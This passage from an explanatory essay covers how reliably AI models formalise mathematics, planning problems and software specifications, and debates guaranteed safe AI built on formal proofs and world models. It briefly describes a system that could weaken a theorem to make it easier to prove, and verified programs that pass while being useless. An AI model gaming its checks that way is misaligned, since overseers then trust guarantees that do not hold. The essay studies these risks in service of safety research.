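The newest models seem much better. The judge rejected 54 translations by GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, but a further review by Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol classified only 4 of these as translation errors and attributed most of the rest to mistakes by the judge. The true error rate may be higher, because nobody reviewed the translations that the judge accepted. The textbooks are also public, so the models may have seen them in training.

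A low error rate can still be too high for a theorem that rests on many new definitions. If each of 500 definitions has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that all are right is less than 1%. A misstated intermediate result is less of a risk than a misstated final theorem, which has no later steps to expose the mistake. Tao (2026) reported in *A small cautionary tale with autoformalization* that AlphaProof had quickly proved the wrong inequality. In the Lean version, 3/2 meant division of natural numbers, which rounds down, so n^(3/2) meant n¹. Tao expected such a mistake to surface when later steps used the result, as long as the final theorem was stated correctly.

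### From a description to a planning problem

Designs such as LLM+P, in which a model writes a planning problem for a conventional planner, depend on the same kind of translation. In 2024, *Planetarium* found that GPT-4o's PDDL descriptions looked valid 94.4% of the time but were correct only 24.8% of the time.

By 2026, mismatches between the formal statement and the intended meaning had largely stopped being a problem for simple domains. Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, gave models the rules of a domain and asked them to write individual problems. On 60 problems drawn from Planetarium, all of Claude Opus 4.7's final versions matched the reference in meaning. The result is less clear for problems with timing and quantities. Automatic checks accepted 93% to 100% of the versions that GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 wrote, but only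 7% to 25% matched the reference. The comparison with the reference ignores names but requires the same facts and the same quantity to optimise, so it counts some harmless differences as failures. The true error rate is somewhere between the failure rates from the automatic checks and from this comparison.

Models also do well when the task is narrow. Balyo and Chrpa (2026), in *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, found that six models translated video game testers' goals correctly more than 92% of the time, with the best reaching 96%.

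Writing the rules as well is harder. *On the Limit of Language Models as Planning Formalizers* (Huang and Zhang, 2024) found that models did worse as the descriptions became more natural. People leave out what seems obvious. Someone told that a block is on top of a stack knows that nothing is on it, but the models often failed to write that the block was "clear". GPT-4o also left out that unstacking a block makes the one below it clear.

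In *PDDLCoder* (2026), Laule, Hauswirth and colleagues let an agent write the rules and the problem, call a planner and revise its files. They then ran the plans in simulators that the agent had not seen. The plans worked for 89.6% of 106 problems, compared with at most 45.3% for adapted versions of earlier methods. In one domain, coloured rings are stacked on pegs, and the description omits the rule that a robot can't pull a ring out from under another. Models often left this rule out of the PDDL, so the planner found plans that were correct for the formal problem but impossible for the robot.

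### Software that models write and prove

Dafny turns a program and its specification into logical formulas and passes them to an automatic solver. Verus does much the same for Rust programs. In Lean, the model usually has to write more of the proof. For a program that sorts by inserting one number at a time, the model might supply the loop invariant that the first i numbers are in order. The verifier checks that the invariant holds before the loop starts, that each repetition preserves it, and that it implies the specification when the loop ends. If a check fails, the verifier reports which one, and the model tries again.

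Models have become good at this when the specification is fixed. DafnyBench is a set of Dafny programs with the proof hints removed. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) reports that the best success rate rose from about 68% in the original study to about 89% for the best single model in a later one, and that for about 96% of the programs, at least one of the later models succeeded. In the 2025 benchmark of more than 12,000 specifications mentioned earlier, models also had to write the code, and they did best in Dafny and worst in Lean.

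*AlgoVeri* (2026) examines why models perform differently across languages. In Dafny, models soon write code that the verifier can parse, and then work on the logic. In Verus, they keep making syntax errors, probably because the code must follow the rules of both Rust and Verus. In Lean, they often cite theorems that don't exist.

These scores don't measure whether the specification was worth proving. When models must also write the specification from an English description, the task is harder to do and to score. *From Natural Language to Verified Code* (2026) tried seven open models on 11 problems without extra guidance. Most never produced a program that Dafny accepted, though Gemma 4-31B did for 6 of the 11. An accepted program may still be as useless as the sorting program that returns an empty list. *SkillForge* (2026) therefore counts programs that pass the verifier separately from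 those that also behave the same as a reference program.

A theorem about good software can be weak too. The proof about the zlib compression library, described earlier, guarantees that decompressing a compressed file returns the original. It doesn't require the compressed file to be smaller, so a "compressor" that left every file unchanged would satisfy it. This does little harm, since anyone can see whether files get smaller, but the theorem also doesn't ensure that other programs can read the compressed files.

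Omissions are more dangerous in security because attackers look for them. Researchers had proved that the procedure for joining a protected Wi-Fi network keeps the encryption key secret. In 2017, Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens showed that an attacker could read some traffic by tricking a device into reinstalling a key it was already using, which reset a counter whose values must never repeat. The attack didn't reveal the key, so the proofs were correct, but they had not covered when a device installs the key.

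### Checking the specification

If no proof can settle whether a specification is right, people need other evidence, such as tests on examples. A good specification for sorting should accept [1, 2, 3] as the output for [3, 1, 2] and reject [], [0, 0, 0] and [1, 2]. The first version of our specification would have failed this test. Simulators can provide similar tests for planning. PDDLCoder also has a second model compare each plan with the original description without seeing the PDDL, which can catch errors such as pulling a ring from under another. These tests find only the mistakes that the chosen examples reveal.

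Another method is round-trip translation, in which a model translates the formal statement back into ordinary language and someone compares the result with the original. Bastounis and colleagues object that this requires two more judgements: whether the back-translation is faithful and whether it means the same as the original. A model might also render Tao's faulty inequality as "n to the power 3/2", because that is how it looks in the code.

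Several independent translations can provide stronger evidence, because Lean can check a proof that two formal statements are equivalent. Zhang and colleagues compared translations that a human expert had confirmed with other accepted translations of the same statements. They proved 113 of the 183 pairs equivalent. The search found no proof for the other 70, but those pairs may still be equivalent. Agreement is weaker evidence when the translators aren't independent, since two models that misread a sentence in the same way will produce equivalent wrong statements.

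In practice, a person usually makes the last check, but people disagree too. In one of Zhang and colleagues' samples, pairs of reviewers agreed on 76% to 91% of the translations. Reviewers scored the faulty statement about matrices 10, 5 and 2 out of 10. Models are not yet a reliable replacement for people. When Rosa and colleagues checked 24 verdicts by an older model, GPT-4.1 mini, on whether a planning problem was faithful to its description, they agreed with 13, barely better than chance. Meta also relied mainly on models to check its formalised textbooks. It claimed to have formalised 56% of the target statements in one book, but a Lean user quoted by Bastounis and colleagues could not find any accurate ones.

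It helps to keep the person's checking task small and do it before the proof search begins. In *LeanFlow* (2026), by Milikić, Guilloud and colleagues, a reviewer model approves each formal statement, which is then locked so that the system can't make the theorem easier while trying to prove it. A person could approve the statements instead. Quanta Magazine reports that independent experts are also satisfied with some very large translations by Axiom Math, including one of an algebraic geometry textbook.

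### When the statement is about the world

A proof about a sorting program concerns lists, which the formal language describes completely. The three-part framework of guaranteed safe AI also needs a formal model of the system's surroundings, which any formal language can capture only in part.

Suppose there is a proof that a warehouse robot never comes within a metre of a person. The proof covers the positions the robot's cameras detect, so it may not cover someone behind a shelf. The robot may also keep its distance and still knock a rack onto a worker, if the world model doesn't include falling racks. And workers who get used to the robot, like drivers who get used to self-driving cars, may take risks its designers never considered.

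A language model can also mistranslate the rule itself. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, calls this the "translation bottleneck". Suppose someone tells a robot to stay out of a laboratory while an alarm is on, but the model writes a formula that only forbids entering during the alarm. A robot already inside when the alarm starts can stay there, and the verifier will report no violation. The survey found no study with an error rate below 10% on open-ended tasks, and it describes proving that a translation is correct as an open problem.

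Some harms are hard to define even in English. A specification can forbid a chatbot from giving instructions for making any poison on a list, but people disagree about when persuasion becomes manipulation. A proof that the chatbot never triggers a manipulation classifier would have the same weakness as BEAVER's bounds on toxic language, since the classifier can be wrong.

### Objections to guaranteed safe AI, and the replies

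In the 2024 essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson uses several of these points to argue against the whole approach. Proofs are about symbols, so claims about the physical world are only as good as the model connecting the two. The most worrying threats involve things like human bodies and societies, which are far too complex to model rigorously. Even with a good model, nobody could measure the starting conditions precisely enough. Dickson also doubts that AI will remove these obstacles before it becomes dangerous, and adds that someone would have to inspect each machine to confirm that it is the one the proof describes.

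Dalrymple and colleagues accept the first point, since they define every guarantee relative to a world model. They reply to the others that a safety proof often needs much less than an accurate simulation. It can use a conservative model, which sets limits on what could happen rather than predicting what will. For example, the proof about the heating controller needed no weather forecast, only the assumption that draughts and sunshine can't shift the temperature by more than 1 degree a minute. The same argument shows that the temperature stays within twice the largest possible shift, so the promise to stay within 5 degrees would still hold with shifts of up to 2.5 degrees a minute. Rough measurements are enough as long as the model allows for their error.

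This works well for heating and for many machines, but caution has drawbacks. The self-driving car in the earlier example needed a gap of just over 28 metres on a dry road and 45 metres on a wet one. If the world model also allowed for ice, on which the brakes might slow the car by only 1 m/s², the car would need a gap of 195 metres at all times, and other cars would constantly pull into it. A model of human society cautious enough to be safe might rule out every action an AI could take.

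Narrow specifications, like the earlier one for a DNA synthesiser, avoid some of this because they need only a list of forbidden sequences and a model of the machine, not a model of the human body. But such a proof doesn't cover unlisted dangerous sequences or other synthesisers without this protection.

Dickson's doubt about timing looks half right so far. Since 2024, AI has made proofs far easier to produce and translations into Lean more accurate, faster than most critics expected. But these advances are in mathematics and code, where the formal language already describes the subject. They don't provide a tested model of how a virus spreads or how a crowd reacts.

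Proponents also argue, as described earlier, that a world predictable enough for an AI's dangerous plans must be predictable enough to model. But the comparison favours the critics, because an attacker has to predict what will happen along only one route, while a proof of safety has to cover every route the system could take. Developers can reduce the number of routes by letting an AI act only through a narrow channel, such as proposing power grid settings that a verifier must approve. An assistant that can talk freely with people and use the internet has no such channel.
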